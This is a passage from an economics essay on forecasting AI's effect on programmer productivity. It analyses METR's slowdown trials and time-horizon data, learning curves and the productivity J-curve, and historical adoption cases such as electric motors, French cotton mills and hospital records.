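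The figure for any one model can be very imprecise. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a gap equal to more than a year of growth even at the recent pace. The interval was this wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones, so the tests could not show clearly where its abilities ended. METR has since added much longer tasks. A trend across many models is also more reliable than the figure for one of them.

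If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would have more than doubled between March 2025 and the start of the follow-up in August, and doubled again by the end of the year. The follow-up's results therefore average over tools that improved while it ran, and they were already somewhat out of date when METR published them.

Time horizons do not translate directly into uplift. At the same pace, they would have grown about fivefold between March and December 2025, while the uplift measured in METR's trials rose by at most a factor of 1.45. One reason is that somebody still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time.

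Most of the test tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The growth in time horizons is strong evidence that the tools of early 2025 were soon obsolete, but weak evidence about how much faster research as a whole became.

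### The change from 2025 to 2026

The follow-up alone can't rule out that AI made no difference to programmers' speed. There is somewhat better evidence that AI's effect improved between the two trials, which also matters for forecasting. The returning programmers' uplift was 1.45 times the uplift in the first trial. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a range of about 1.05 to 2.0, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If selection hid part of the gain in the follow-up, the true improvement was larger.

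The factor could also be too high. The calculation compares ten returning programmers with all 16 from the first trial, and AI may have slowed those ten less than the others from the start. The first result may also have been partly bad luck, in which case a second trial would probably have given a higher uplift even with the same tools.

Self-reports also suggest an improvement. In METR's survey of technical workers, the typical respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.5, but its closeness to 1.45 means little, because self-reports are unreliable and respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later.

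AI tools very likely helped experienced programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. It is also likely, though less certain, that the average effect had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Its size is still unclear. The evidence fits an average uplift anywhere from just above 1 to about 2 for experienced open-source programmers in early 2026, and some individuals probably gained much more.

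For late 2026, the pilot supports a further gain on at least one research task, but it can't update the comparison with working by hand. A forecaster should therefore replace 0.84 with a wide range above 1 as the estimate of current coding uplift.

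## Working out which kind of slowdown it is

The improvement since early 2025 doesn't explain why AI tools slowed programmers down. The cause matters because slowdowns of the same size can lead to very different results later.

Two hypothetical teams each produce 100 units of work in 100 hours without AI. One adopts a good tool and spends 20 hours rebuilding its workflow, for example by writing automated tests and instructions for the AI. It works 10% faster in the remaining 80 hours, so it produces 80 × 1.1 = 88 units. The other team keeps its old workflow and adopts a poor tool that cuts its speed by 12%, so it also produces 88 units.

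Once the rebuilding is finished, the team with the good tool can spend all 100 hours on production, which gives 110 units even if the new workflow is no better than the old one. If the new workflow makes people another 27% faster, output reaches 140. The team with the poor tool stays at 88. A forecaster who knows only that a team produced 88 units in its first 100 hours can't tell whether its output will rise or stay the same.

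An early slowdown can have at least four causes: users are still learning, they are putting effort into changes that will help later, the tool has disrupted routines that worked, or the tool is not good enough for the task. Several of these can be true at once.

### Users who are still learning

People usually get faster at using a tool as they practice, but by less and less. A simple learning curve for uplift is

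u(h) = U − (U − u₀) × e^(−h/τ)

Here u(h) is the uplift after h hours of practice, u₀ is the uplift at the start, and U is the highest uplift the user can reach with this tool. The constant τ is the number of hours of practice the user needs to close about 63% of the gap between u₀ and U.

Suppose a programmer's uplift starts at 0.84, as in the 2025 trial, and could eventually reach 1.2. If τ is 50 hours, AI stops slowing the programmer down after about 29 hours, and uplift reaches 1.15 after 100 hours. Someone who measured only the first week or so would see a slowdown, even though the tool would save time for years afterward.

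The ceiling U matters as much as the pace. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) notes that practice has raised productivity enormously in some activities, but that the gains on any single process probably have a limit. Practice could therefore turn a slowdown into a speedup, but AI research couldn't keep accelerating year after year without better tools.

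When a user switches to a better tool, part of what they learned about the old one no longer applies. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model a user who doesn't know the best way to use a technology and learns more with each use. Switching to a better technology temporarily reduces the user's expertise, and a bigger technological leap reduces it more. By this reasoning, a programmer should lose little expertise when switching to a new AI model in the same code editor, but much more when moving from writing code to supervising several agents.

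For example, the programmer whose uplift has reached 1.15 might switch to a tool that starts at 0.9 and has a ceiling of 1.8. Uplift falls by more than a fifth on the day of the switch. At the same pace of learning, it returns to 1.15 after about 16 hours and reaches 1.47 after 50. If the programmer then switches to another new tool, uplift never gets close to the 1.8 ceiling. When tools change quickly, measurements can therefore understate what each tool could do for a practiced user.

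Expecting a temporary loss can also keep skilled people from switching. In the 1996 model, users who care only about immediate results may stay with the old technology they have mastered, while less skilled users, who have less to lose, adopt the new one and may overtake them. A later paper, *Learning-by-doing and the choice of technology: the role of patience*, shows that this can also happen when users look ahead but give little weight to the future. Sufficiently patient experts switch early enough that novices never overtake them.

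If working without AI counts as the old technology, the programmers in the 2025 trial had a lot of expertise to lose, since they had spent an average of five years on their projects. The theory would then predict a larger initial loss for them than for most programmers, but not how large it would be or how long it would last.

### Investment that nobody counts

The team that spent 20 hours on its workflow was making a complementary investment, which is time or money put into the training, reorganization, software and processes that a new technology needs before it raises productivity. Company accounts record the price of computers but mostly leave out the value of a better process or a trained employee.

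Suppose we value the new workflow at the 22 units the team could have produced with the new tool in the 20 hours it spent on the workflow. The team then produced 110 units of value in its first 100 hours, 88 from ordinary output and 22 from the workflow. Its productivity rose by 10%, but appears to have fallen by 12% if we count only the ordinary output.

Later the error reverses. When the team produces 140 units in 100 hours, its productivity appears to have risen by 40% from its level before AI. But the team is now also using the workflow it built earlier, an input that doesn't appear in the accounts. The tool itself still makes people only 10% faster, and the rest of the gain is the return on the earlier investment.

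Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, apply this idea to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI, which many industries can use and which keep improving. They start from growth accounting, the standard way to measure productivity growth in a company or a country:

g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_N × g_N + g_TFP

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth rates of output, capital and labor, while s_K and s_N are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. The last term, g_TFP, is the growth of total factor productivity, the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. Because economists calculate it as a remainder, any output or input they fail to count affects it.

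Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 draft gives the resulting error as

g*_TFP − g_TFP = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g_Iⱼ − g_K)

The symbols mean:

- g*_TFP is true productivity growth, and g_TFP is measured productivity growth.
- j stands for a kind of capital, such as computers, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all kinds.
- zⱼ is the price of one unit of new capital of that kind.
- λⱼ is what the unit is worth to the company once it is installed, including the training and reorganization that go with it.
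- Iⱼ is the number of units the company buys, and Y is its measured output.
- g_Iⱼ is the growth rate of this investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

The first bracket is the uncounted value that comes with each dollar of recorded investment, and the second is recorded investment as a share of output. The third is the gap between the growth rates of investment and the existing stock of capital. The first two determine the size of the error for a given gap, and the third determines its direction. When investment grows faster than the capital stock, the output missing from the accounts (new processes and skills) grows faster than the missing input (the use of older ones), so measured productivity growth is too low.

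Suppose a company's recorded spending on computers equals 10% of its output, and each dollar comes with another dollar of uncounted training and reorganization. At first, its investment grows by 30% a year and its capital stock by 5%. The error is 1 × 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.025, so measured productivity growth is 2.5 percentage points too low. Later, investment grows by only 2% a year while the stock grows by 12%. The error becomes 1 × 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.12) = −0.01, so measured growth is 1 percentage point too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though the company is still making uncounted investments. Plotted over time, measured productivity growth dips below true growth and then rises above it, which gives the curve its J shape.

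Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated λ/z by comparing companies' stock market values with the assets on their books. In the 2018 draft, a dollar of ordinary assets added about one dollar to a company's market value, while a dollar of accumulated research and development added between $1.90 and $3.00, depending on the calculation. They take the excess as a sign that valuable assets are missing from the books. After a correction of this kind for hardware and software, the 2021 version estimates that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

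This method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they are too enthusiastic about a technology, high share prices will look like hidden assets. US economic growth was slower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and how much of the shortfall AI can explain depends on how much uncounted investment accompanied each dollar of recorded AI investment. By the draft's calculation, AI could explain the entire shortfall in 2017 only if that figure was $2.70 to $4.10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this plausible for 2017, but not for most of the earlier years, when companies invested much less in AI.

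The model also assumes that companies invest in training and reorganization up to the point where the expected returns equal the cost, so the investment pays off on average. A forecast needs to establish that payoff, not assume it. The assumption is reasonable for companies that know what they are buying, but less safe for a new tool whose users overestimate how much it helps them, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did.

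### Disruption of routines that worked

A fall in measured productivity can also be a real loss, with no hidden asset to make up for it. Suppose a programming team usually discusses designs before anyone writes code. With AI, people generate code immediately, the discussions stop, and the team spends 12 more hours out of every 100 fixing parts that don't fit together. Output falls from 100 units to 88, and the team builds nothing in those 12 hours that will help it later.

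The team that rebuilt its workflow also delivered only 88 units, so its customers got less. The difference is that the team got a new workflow in exchange for the missing output. In practice the two kinds of slowdown often occur together, because reorganizing work usually causes some confusion.

Following work by the economist Robert Lucas in 1967, the J-curve model assumes that a company loses some output whenever it installs new capital, and that this loss rises more than proportionally with the amount installed at once. The value λ includes both this loss and uncounted assets. A high λ/z therefore doesn't show how much of a slowdown came from building useful processes and how much from changing too fast.

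Direct evidence on how people work can help distinguish the kinds of slowdown. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines American factories that adopted AI. It attributes their early losses to disruption from adopting AI as well as to mismeasurement, because there were physical signs of disruption, such as growing stocks of half-finished goods.

A team slowed by disruption may recover its output by bringing back its design discussions or finding a replacement that suits AI better. It may also never notice what it has lost. Time alone doesn't repair a routine, so a forecaster who expects a recovery should be able to say who is likely to fix the problem and how.

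### A tool that is not good enough

Sometimes the tool simply fails too often. Take a task that a programmer can do by hand in an hour. Trying it with AI first takes 25 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the AI succeeds, the task is done; if not, the programmer discards the result and spends an hour doing the work by hand. With a success rate of p, the average time in minutes is

25 + (1 − p) × 60

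At a success rate of 25%, the task takes 70 minutes on average, 17% longer than by hand. At 60%, it takes 49 minutes, 18% less than by hand. The break-even point is about 42%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how higher reliability can turn a slowdown into a speedup of about the same size. At 25%, the AI was already doing a quarter of the tasks correctly, but the time lost on the other three quarters hid this ability.

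In this case, uplift depends on the tool. It stays low while the tool stays the same, and it can quickly rise above 1 when a more reliable tool arrives. If AI progress stopped at a success rate of 40%, anyone who kept trying AI on every task would be slowed down permanently.

Users can reduce the slowdown by choosing which tasks to give the AI. A programmer who could tell in advance which tasks the AI would get right could use it only for those and save 35 minutes on each, even if the AI succeeded on only 25% of all tasks. Learning to make this judgment can help as much as learning how to use the tool, but it is hard for people who don't realize that the tool is slowing them down.

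The way people set up a model also affects its success rate. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers in the 2025 trial typically had the AI generate no more than a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) at a time. The same models might have been more useful if the programmers had run many attempts in parallel and had another model pick the best. However, the small amount of generated text doesn't explain why earlier studies found speedups, since their participants also generated little.

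### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can help a forecaster tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Same user, same tool, more time | Same user, newer tool | Signs of investment | Where losses are largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning | Gets faster, then levels off | May slow down at first if the new tool works differently | Hours of practice or training | Among people new to the tool |
| Complementary investment | Gets faster when the investment ends and starts to pay off | Keeps the gains if the investment also suits the new tool | Time spent on new processes, tests or documentation | Where the most rebuilding remains to be done |
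| Disruption | Recovers only if someone repairs or replaces the routines | May suffer a new disruption | Possibly none; backlogs and abandoned practices instead | Where the old routines worked best |
| Tool not good enough | Changes little | Gets faster soon | None needed | On tasks where the tool often fails |

To find out whether users get better with a tool, researchers would need to follow the same people for months without changing the tool, and keep assigning some of their tasks to be done without AI. They should measure how fast people work with AI as well as the uplift, because uplift also rises if people get slower at working without AI. Finding no improvement is evidence against learning only if the study lasted long enough for learning to show.

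**Does the same user improve with a newer tool?** An immediate gain is good evidence that the old tool was limiting people, because some of their expertise with it should not have carried over to the new one. A gain that appears a year later is harder to interpret, because people have also had another year of practice. A fair comparison would require some of them to go back to the old tool, or to have kept using it throughout.

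**Is the investment visible?** A record of how people spent their time would distinguish the two teams that produced 88 units. One produced 1.1 units per hour of production and spent 20 hours on something else, while the other produced 0.88 units per hour and spent no time on rebuilding. Without such a record, one can look for training sessions, new automated tests or changes to code review rules. If nobody invested anything, there's no reason to expect a return. Visible investment is still weak evidence of future gains, since people also invest in tools that fail.

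**Are losses concentrated where complements are missing?** If a tool speeds up teams that have good automated tests and slows down teams that don't, the missing tests are probably part of the problem, and writing them should help. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a similar pattern, with the strongest gains at companies that were digitally mature before they adopted AI. But well-equipped teams may also have better managers or easier work. It would be more convincing to give tests to a random half of the teams that lack them and see whether the tool then helps those teams more.

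### Applying the tests to the 2025 trial

The programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, which is evidence against quick learning. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown either. Cursor is based on VS Code, a popular editor, and works almost identically to it when the AI features are off. Programmers who used comparable editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

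The trial could have missed slow learning. In the earlier learning curve, uplift starts at 0.84 and has a ceiling of 1.2. If τ were 200 hours, uplift would reach only 0.92 after 50 hours, which the trial was far too small to distinguish from 0.84, but it would reach 1.15 after 400 hours. If τ were 15 hours, uplift would reach about 1.19 after 50 hours, and the data should have shown some sign of a change that large.

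The follow-up is the best evidence on the effect of newer tools. Ten returning programmers had an uplift of 1.22, but they had also had months to practice, so the comparison mixes the effects of practice and newer tools. They may also have reorganized their work around the tools. Some participants in the follow-up told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks with AI agents, choosing work that suited the AI.

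METR could have separated the effect of practice from that of better tools by asking some returning programmers to use the early-2025 models again. If they had still been slow with those models, practice would have explained little of the improvement. The closest evidence is METR's later fixed-task pilot, in which the newer model helped more and a difference in practice is unlikely to be the reason. Better tools are therefore a credible explanation for much of the gain, although the pilot tested other models.

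The test for investment gives the clearest result, because the trial timed single tasks, not a reorganization. METR gave the programmers basic training in Cursor and checked that they could use it to edit files, accept changes and undo them. METR did not count any time they spent improving their setup between tasks, so that time could not have caused the slowdown.

The programmers also had little reason to make such investments for the sake of the trial. They completed an average of 8.5 tasks each with AI allowed, or roughly 17 hours of work. Someone who spent five hours writing instructions for the AI would have had to save almost 30% of that time to break even before the trial ended. A few may have invested time within tasks, for example by refining a prompt they could use again. But the trial did not measure the kind of investment that would make later gains likely, so it would be a mistake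 to treat the 19% slowdown as the first part of a productivity J-curve.

There is little sign that AI disrupted the programmers' established routines. After colleagues reviewed their code, programmers spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Becker and colleagues found that the code submitted for review was of similar quality with and without AI. The trial could not have detected slower damage, such as a team gradually losing its understanding of its own code.

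The evidence on missing complements is ambiguous. The AI lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge. One programmer compared it to a new contributor and said it edited the wrong places. Writing this knowledge down would have been a complementary investment and might have helped. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks, where programmers rely most on what they know, which fits this explanation. But it would also be larger there if experts were already so fast that AI had little to add. All the projects were large and mature, so the trial offers no comparison with projects that had already made their knowledge available to the AI.

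Much of the remaining evidence concerns the tool. Every programmer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 75% said they read every line of it. Rush guessed in the reply to Willison that no single factor explained the slowdown, and that seems right. Still, the most likely main cause is that the AI of early 2025 was not reliable enough for demanding work on projects its users knew very well. Slow learning may also have contributed, but complementary investment probably contributed very little.

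A forecaster who reached this conclusion in mid-2025 would have had to base the forecast mainly on how quickly AI was becoming more reliable, because the passage of time alone was no reason to expect a recovery. If reliability was improving fast, a 19% slowdown could have turned into a speedup within a year or so, even among programmers who barely changed how they worked.

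## What happened after earlier slowdowns

A forecaster in 2025 could also have found reason in history to expect a recovery. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from replacing steam engines with electric power. A forecast based on such examples requires knowing how often an early loss led to a later gain, how long that took, and what distinguished those cases from others.

Four cases have good data. Productivity fell in only two of them, AI in American factories and electronic records in American hospitals. With electric power and mechanized cotton spinning, the gains came late or unevenly, but there is little sign that producers did worse than they had with the old technology.

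### AI in American factories

The closest case involves an older kind of AI. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to find out how manufacturers used AI in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Factories used it to spot defects in pictures of their products, predict when machines would need maintenance, or forecast sales. McElheran, Yang and colleagues report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

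The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of AI use. They estimated that in 2021, plants one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.3% less productive than plants with similar size, industry, equipment and management.

If well-run plants adopt AI first, such a comparison will understate the harm AI does, because the plants' other strengths will offset some of it. The result also depends on accounting for the value of each plant's buildings and machines. Without that adjustment, the difference was close to zero.

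They therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that makes a plant more likely to use AI but has no other connection with its productivity. They chose the answer to a survey question about obstacles to AI, in which about 12% of plants named a lack of AI expertise. The calculation has three steps:

1. Plants that did not name this obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index than similar plants that did.
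2. They also produced about 6% less value with the same number of workers (0.064 on a logarithmic scale).
3. If their extra use of AI is the only reason for the lower output, a full standard deviation of AI use lowers output by 0.064/0.083, or 0.77 on the logarithmic scale. That is a 54% loss of output per worker.

The estimated loss falls to 44% after also accounting for differences in buildings and machines. That corresponds to about $11 million in lost profit, roughly what the average plant earned in a year.

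Dividing by a number as small as 0.083 multiplies every error by 12. Suppose managers who complain about a lack of AI expertise are better informed, and their plants are 1% more productive for that reason. The calculation would turn this 1% into a 12% loss from AI. McElheran and colleagues looked for such a connection in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use, workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single plant. They found no clear difference in productivity, but their estimates for these groups, 2% and 1% lower output, are too imprecise to rule out a connection large enough to matter.

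Even if the method works, the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of sampled plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitized, so they may have had little good data to train the AI on.

Comparing about 55,000 firms with their own past, on the assumption that hardly any used AI in 2012, gives a much smaller estimate. Firms that had adopted one standard deviation more AI by 2017 lost about 2% of their productivity relative to the rest. Errors in measuring AI use tend to push this estimate toward zero, so the true loss may have been larger. An early loss is fairly credible because all three methods show one despite their different weaknesses. For a typical firm, though, a loss of a few percent is much more plausible than 44%.

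The evidence for a recovery is weaker. Between 2017 and 2021, firms that used more AI in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker. These are four-year totals, again for a difference of one standard deviation in AI use. A firm that loses 2% and then gains 0.3% has regained about a sixth of its loss, though this fraction is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. The firms may have started to recover, but the data don't show that they have come out ahead.

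McElheran and colleagues had no instrumental variable for the later period, and they tracked only firms still in business in 2021. They warn that the later gains are less well identified than the losses and probably overstated. The later period also includes the pandemic, when digitally advanced firms may have coped better for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers also can't date the turning point, because they don't know what year each firm started using AI.

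The effect also differs greatly between young and old firms, which the average doesn't show. The study's fitted equations imply the following effects of one standard deviation of AI use.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in output per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% higher | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 0.8% higher | 0.8% |
| 25 years | 2.0% lower | 0.3% |
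| 50 years | 4.0% lower | None |

By these estimates, young firms gained from the start, and the oldest had not begun to recover by 2021. No row shows a fall followed by a full recovery. The estimates are based on equations in which the effect changes smoothly with age, and the evidence that age mattered for the later growth is only moderately strong. But the table shows how an average can fall and then rise even if few firms follow that path.

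Plants at least 25 years old seem to have lost the most productivity because they gave up some effective, established management practices as they adopted AI. For example, they relied less on shop-floor workers to review performance figures, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets. Using earlier estimates of how much such practices contribute to productivity, McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of these plants' productivity loss to abandoning these practices.

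That half comes from dividing a 32% loss by a 68% loss. On a logarithmic scale, where successive losses can be added, the share is 35%. McElheran and colleagues put it at one-third in April 2025, so the later increase probably reflects a different calculation. The main estimate probably changed for the same reason. It was about 60 percentage points in April 2025 and 44% from the July 2025 version onward, and both figures fit the same coefficient, −0.587 on the logarithmic scale.

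The wording changed more than the numbers between the two versions. In the April version, the results were described as "causal evidence" of a J-curve. In the version presented in July 2026, the instrumental-variable results are described as one part of a "collage of evidence" and are not intended as definitive causal estimates.

In 2017, someone inside one of these firms could have checked whether the plant was dropping its performance reviews and whether half-finished goods were piling up. Those signs would have helped explain the loss, but no one could have told from the national data then available whether growth would follow.

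### Electric power in factories

Electric power is the standard example of a technology that took a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. In History News Network's retelling, generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

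A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, so owners stacked them on several floors around the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without most of the shafts and belts, put up lighter buildings, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places this change between 1880 and 1930. Electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but Devine considers the increase in output from the same capital and labor more important.

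Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the decade before. The economist Paul David linked roughly half of this increase to the spread of motors.

Economic historians have since become more cautious about crediting so much of the productivity surge to electric motors. Factories also adopted new management methods in the 1920s, and the wider economy and the labor market changed after the First World War. The motors and these other changes probably reinforced one another, in which case no calculation can assign each a separate share. The surge was also stronger in some countries that electrified their factories than in others, so the motors alone did not determine its size.

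The productivity gains from electric motors arrived about 40 years after the first generating stations. But this delay was not a measured loss like the one in the 2025 trial. National productivity failed to rise early on, partly because few factories used motors. If motors drive 5% of production and raise output there by 20%, total output rises by only 1%, too little to notice in the statistics of 1900.

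An observer at the time could have known that electric motors were still rare, so national productivity figures were poor evidence about their effects. Engineers could also see that it was easier to run a wire to a machine than a rotating shaft. But to predict the surge of the 1920s, the observer would have had to guess when owners would rebuild their factories, and owners with sound buildings and working steam engines had little reason to do so soon.

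### Cotton mills in France

Mechanized cotton spinning shows more clearly how a technology can recover even when most of its early users do not. Before mechanization, French spinners worked at home, each making one thread at a time on a spinning wheel. The new machines spun many threads at once, but they needed water power and close supervision, so owners had to build factories and bring workers into them.

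*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares 340 French cotton mills surveyed in 1806 with 528 mills from a census around 1840. All of these mills already used the new machines, so the comparison covers the period after adoption. Output per worker grew by a factor of about 2.3 over the period, which the paper reports as 82% because it uses a logarithmic scale.

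Most of the improvement took place among the least productive mills. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840, the ratio was 3.2. Productivity almost quadrupled at the 10th percentile, while at the 90th it rose only about 40%.

Most of the weak mills closed rather than improving, and better ones opened. Only about 5% of the mills from 1806 were still operating in 1840. Juhász and colleagues matched mills mainly by the owner's name, so some of the apparent closures may have been sales. But of the places that had only one mill in 1806, just 13% still had a cotton mill under any owner in 1840.

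French metalworks and paper mills also adopted new technologies in these decades, but they had been organized as factories for centuries and did not have to reorganize. In both industries, productivity rose at weak and strong plants alike. Their survival rates were also higher, at about 38% for metalworks and 12% for paper mills, although paper mills had to last more than ten years longer to count as survivors.

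The cotton industry lacked knowledge of how to build and run a mill. Owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton could move from one to the next, carry power to every floor, and keep vibrations from shaking the walls apart. They also had to work out how to pay people whose output depended on the whole production line. Among 59 mills with surviving building plans, those from before 1820 had up to seven floors and varied widely in shape. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were moderately long and narrow.

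Mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive in 1806 than older ones. The difference remained after Juhász and colleagues accounted for the type of machine and the number of spindles per worker. This suggests that lack of practice with the machines was not the main problem, since older mills would then have had an advantage. New owners could copy what had worked elsewhere, whereas existing owners were stuck with their buildings. Mills close to a highly productive mill also did better in 1806, but this advantage had largely disappeared by 1840. Both findings suggest that knowledge of good mill design spread between places.

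The period of poor organization therefore lasted roughly three decades in France. Poor organization probably didn't make the early mills less productive than home spinning. By one estimate, even the first version of the spinning jenny, the oldest of the new machines, tripled output per worker. The cotton mills are better evidence that a new technology can perform far below its potential than that it can perform worse than the technology it replaces.

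An observer in 1806 would have learned much more from the spread of results than from the average. The best mills were already within a factor of about 1.4 of the best mills of 1840 in productivity, so they showed roughly what the technology could do. The observer could not have known whether the other mills would copy them, and most mills operating then never did. An observer who correctly predicted that mechanized spinning would succeed would still usually have been wrong to predict that a particular mill would recover.

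AI research could accelerate even if many of the people and companies that start slowly never catch up. Much of the gain could come from new companies, or from teams that organize their work around AI from the beginning.

### Electronic records in American hospitals

Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records recovered in some places but had lasting losses in others. These systems store patients' test results, prescriptions and histories, and advanced versions let doctors enter orders directly. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) tracked operating costs at thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009. It compared each hospital's costs before and after adoption, adjusting for national trends and differences in local conditions.

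On average, the records did not save money, and in many of the estimates costs per admission rose by 1 to 2%. For advanced systems, costs rose by 1.9% in the first year, then gradually returned to their old level. These averages alone suggest that hospitals recovered from the initial disruption but gained nothing.

The results differ by hospital location. Dranove and colleagues identified counties where an unusually large share of businesses belonged to industries that make or heavily use information technology. Hospitals there could more easily find technicians, consultants and other specialized help. The table compares hospitals' costs from three years after adoption onward with their costs before adoption.

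| System | Counties with much information technology | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic records | 3.4% lower | 1.3% higher, but compatible with no change |
| Advanced records | 2.2% lower, weak evidence | 3.8% higher |

About 43% of the hospitals were in the favorable counties. If the hospitals that adopted advanced systems were split the same way, the average change would be 0.43 × (−2.2) + 0.57 × 3.8, an increase of about 1.2%. That is close to the overall result, but it combines a 2.2% decrease in the favorable counties with a 3.8% increase elsewhere.

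In the favorable counties, the period without savings lasted up to about three years. Elsewhere, the study found that costs were still higher after six years. Local expertise seems to have made the difference, and experience inside the hospital mattered less. Hospitals that already employed more programmers or used more software had lower costs in the first three years with an advanced system, but the others soon caught up, perhaps by hiring the people they needed.

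Costs at hospitals in technology-rich counties could have fallen for some other reason, although costs in the two groups followed similar paths before adoption. Dranove and colleagues also tried instrumental variables, such as the distance to the nearest supplier of record systems, but these gave only weak support. Other studies have found different average effects. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* cites research that found lower costs in Texas and higher costs in California. Cost per admission also doesn't measure quality of care, which could improve even if costs rose.

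People disagreed about whether electronic medical records would save money. In 2005, the research organization RAND predicted that they could save as much as $81 billion a year. A physician at an early adopter replied in 2006 that the forecast assumed too much, for example that the records would replace all of a doctor's clerical staff. In 2009, Congress provided $20 billion in subsidies. Three years later, as The Health Care Blog's *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2012) recounts, physicians from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania criticized the subsidies because a review of the research had found no consistent savings.

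Both sides mostly argued about whether the records worked, as though the answer were the same everywhere. A hospital manager could have asked whether they would work locally. Earlier research on business software had already found that new systems cost less to adopt in cities, and the manager could have looked up which industries were common in the county. This information would not have guaranteed a correct forecast, but it would have been more useful than the national average.

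### The failures that nobody studies

These cases are a poor sample of technologies that start badly. Historians study electric power and cotton spinning because they changed the world. If a machine slows workers down and its buyers return it within a year, it leaves few records and historians have little reason to study it.

Researchers are more likely to study technologies that succeeded, so the research almost certainly overstates how often technologies recover from an early slowdown, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 new technologies reduce productivity at first and 30 of them later succeed. If researchers study 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, they will cover 27 successes and 7 failures. A reader of this research would conclude that 79% of technologies recover from a bad start, when the true figure is 30%.

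Electronic records are a partial exception, because Dranove and colleagues followed hospitals where costs stayed high as well as those where they fell. The study shows that a widely adopted technology can fail to pay off for many users. But electronic records were already a major technology with government support, so the study doesn't show how often new technologies disappear.

The same problem can occur inside a study. Suppose four firms adopt a new technology. Over the next few years, productivity falls by 30% at one, stays the same at another, and rises by 5% and 10% at the other two. The average change is a fall of almost 4%. If the first firm closes before the researchers return, the average for the rest is a 5% rise. The later gains in American manufacturing come only from firms that stayed in business, so they would be overstated if AI users that did badly were more likely to close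 than other firms that did badly.

A study that followed many technology adoptions from the start, whether or not they succeeded, would give a better base rate. The closest is Huggett and Ospina (2001), *Does productivity growth fall after the adoption of new technology?*, which treats a large equipment purchase by a Colombian factory as a sign that it has adopted new technology. The study found that such a purchase at first reduces the plant's productivity growth. It did not select purchases that later became famous, so the result suggests that early losses are fairly common with ordinary investments as well as great inventions.

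However, the main finding concerns the early loss, so a forecaster can't use it to determine what share of plants recovered. Productivity growth can also fall while productivity keeps rising, only more slowly than before. A plant that buys more machines of a kind it already owns has not adopted a new technology.

The study also has survivorship bias. An earlier draft, *Does Productivity Fall After the Adoption of New Technology?* (1998), covers 1974 to 1991 and uses only the 2,158 plants, out of 14,181 in the records, that had complete data for every year. Huggett and Ospina restricted the sample mainly to reduce measurement errors, but this excluded any plant that made a disastrous purchase and closed during those years. Even a complete count of recoveries in the sample would therefore be too optimistic. Huggett and Ospina also noted that most research on learning curves had measured how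 plants improve and paid little attention to what they lose when they switch technologies.

Early losses are probably not universal. *Investment Vintage Capital and Productivity*, a study of incorporated Italian firms, found that firms with a recent large investment were more productive than firms whose comparable investments were older. If every large investment caused a long slump, the recent investors should have been less productive. This is only a comparison between firms, and productive firms may simply invest more often. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every useful technology has to go through an early dip in productivity.

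### What base rate a forecaster can use

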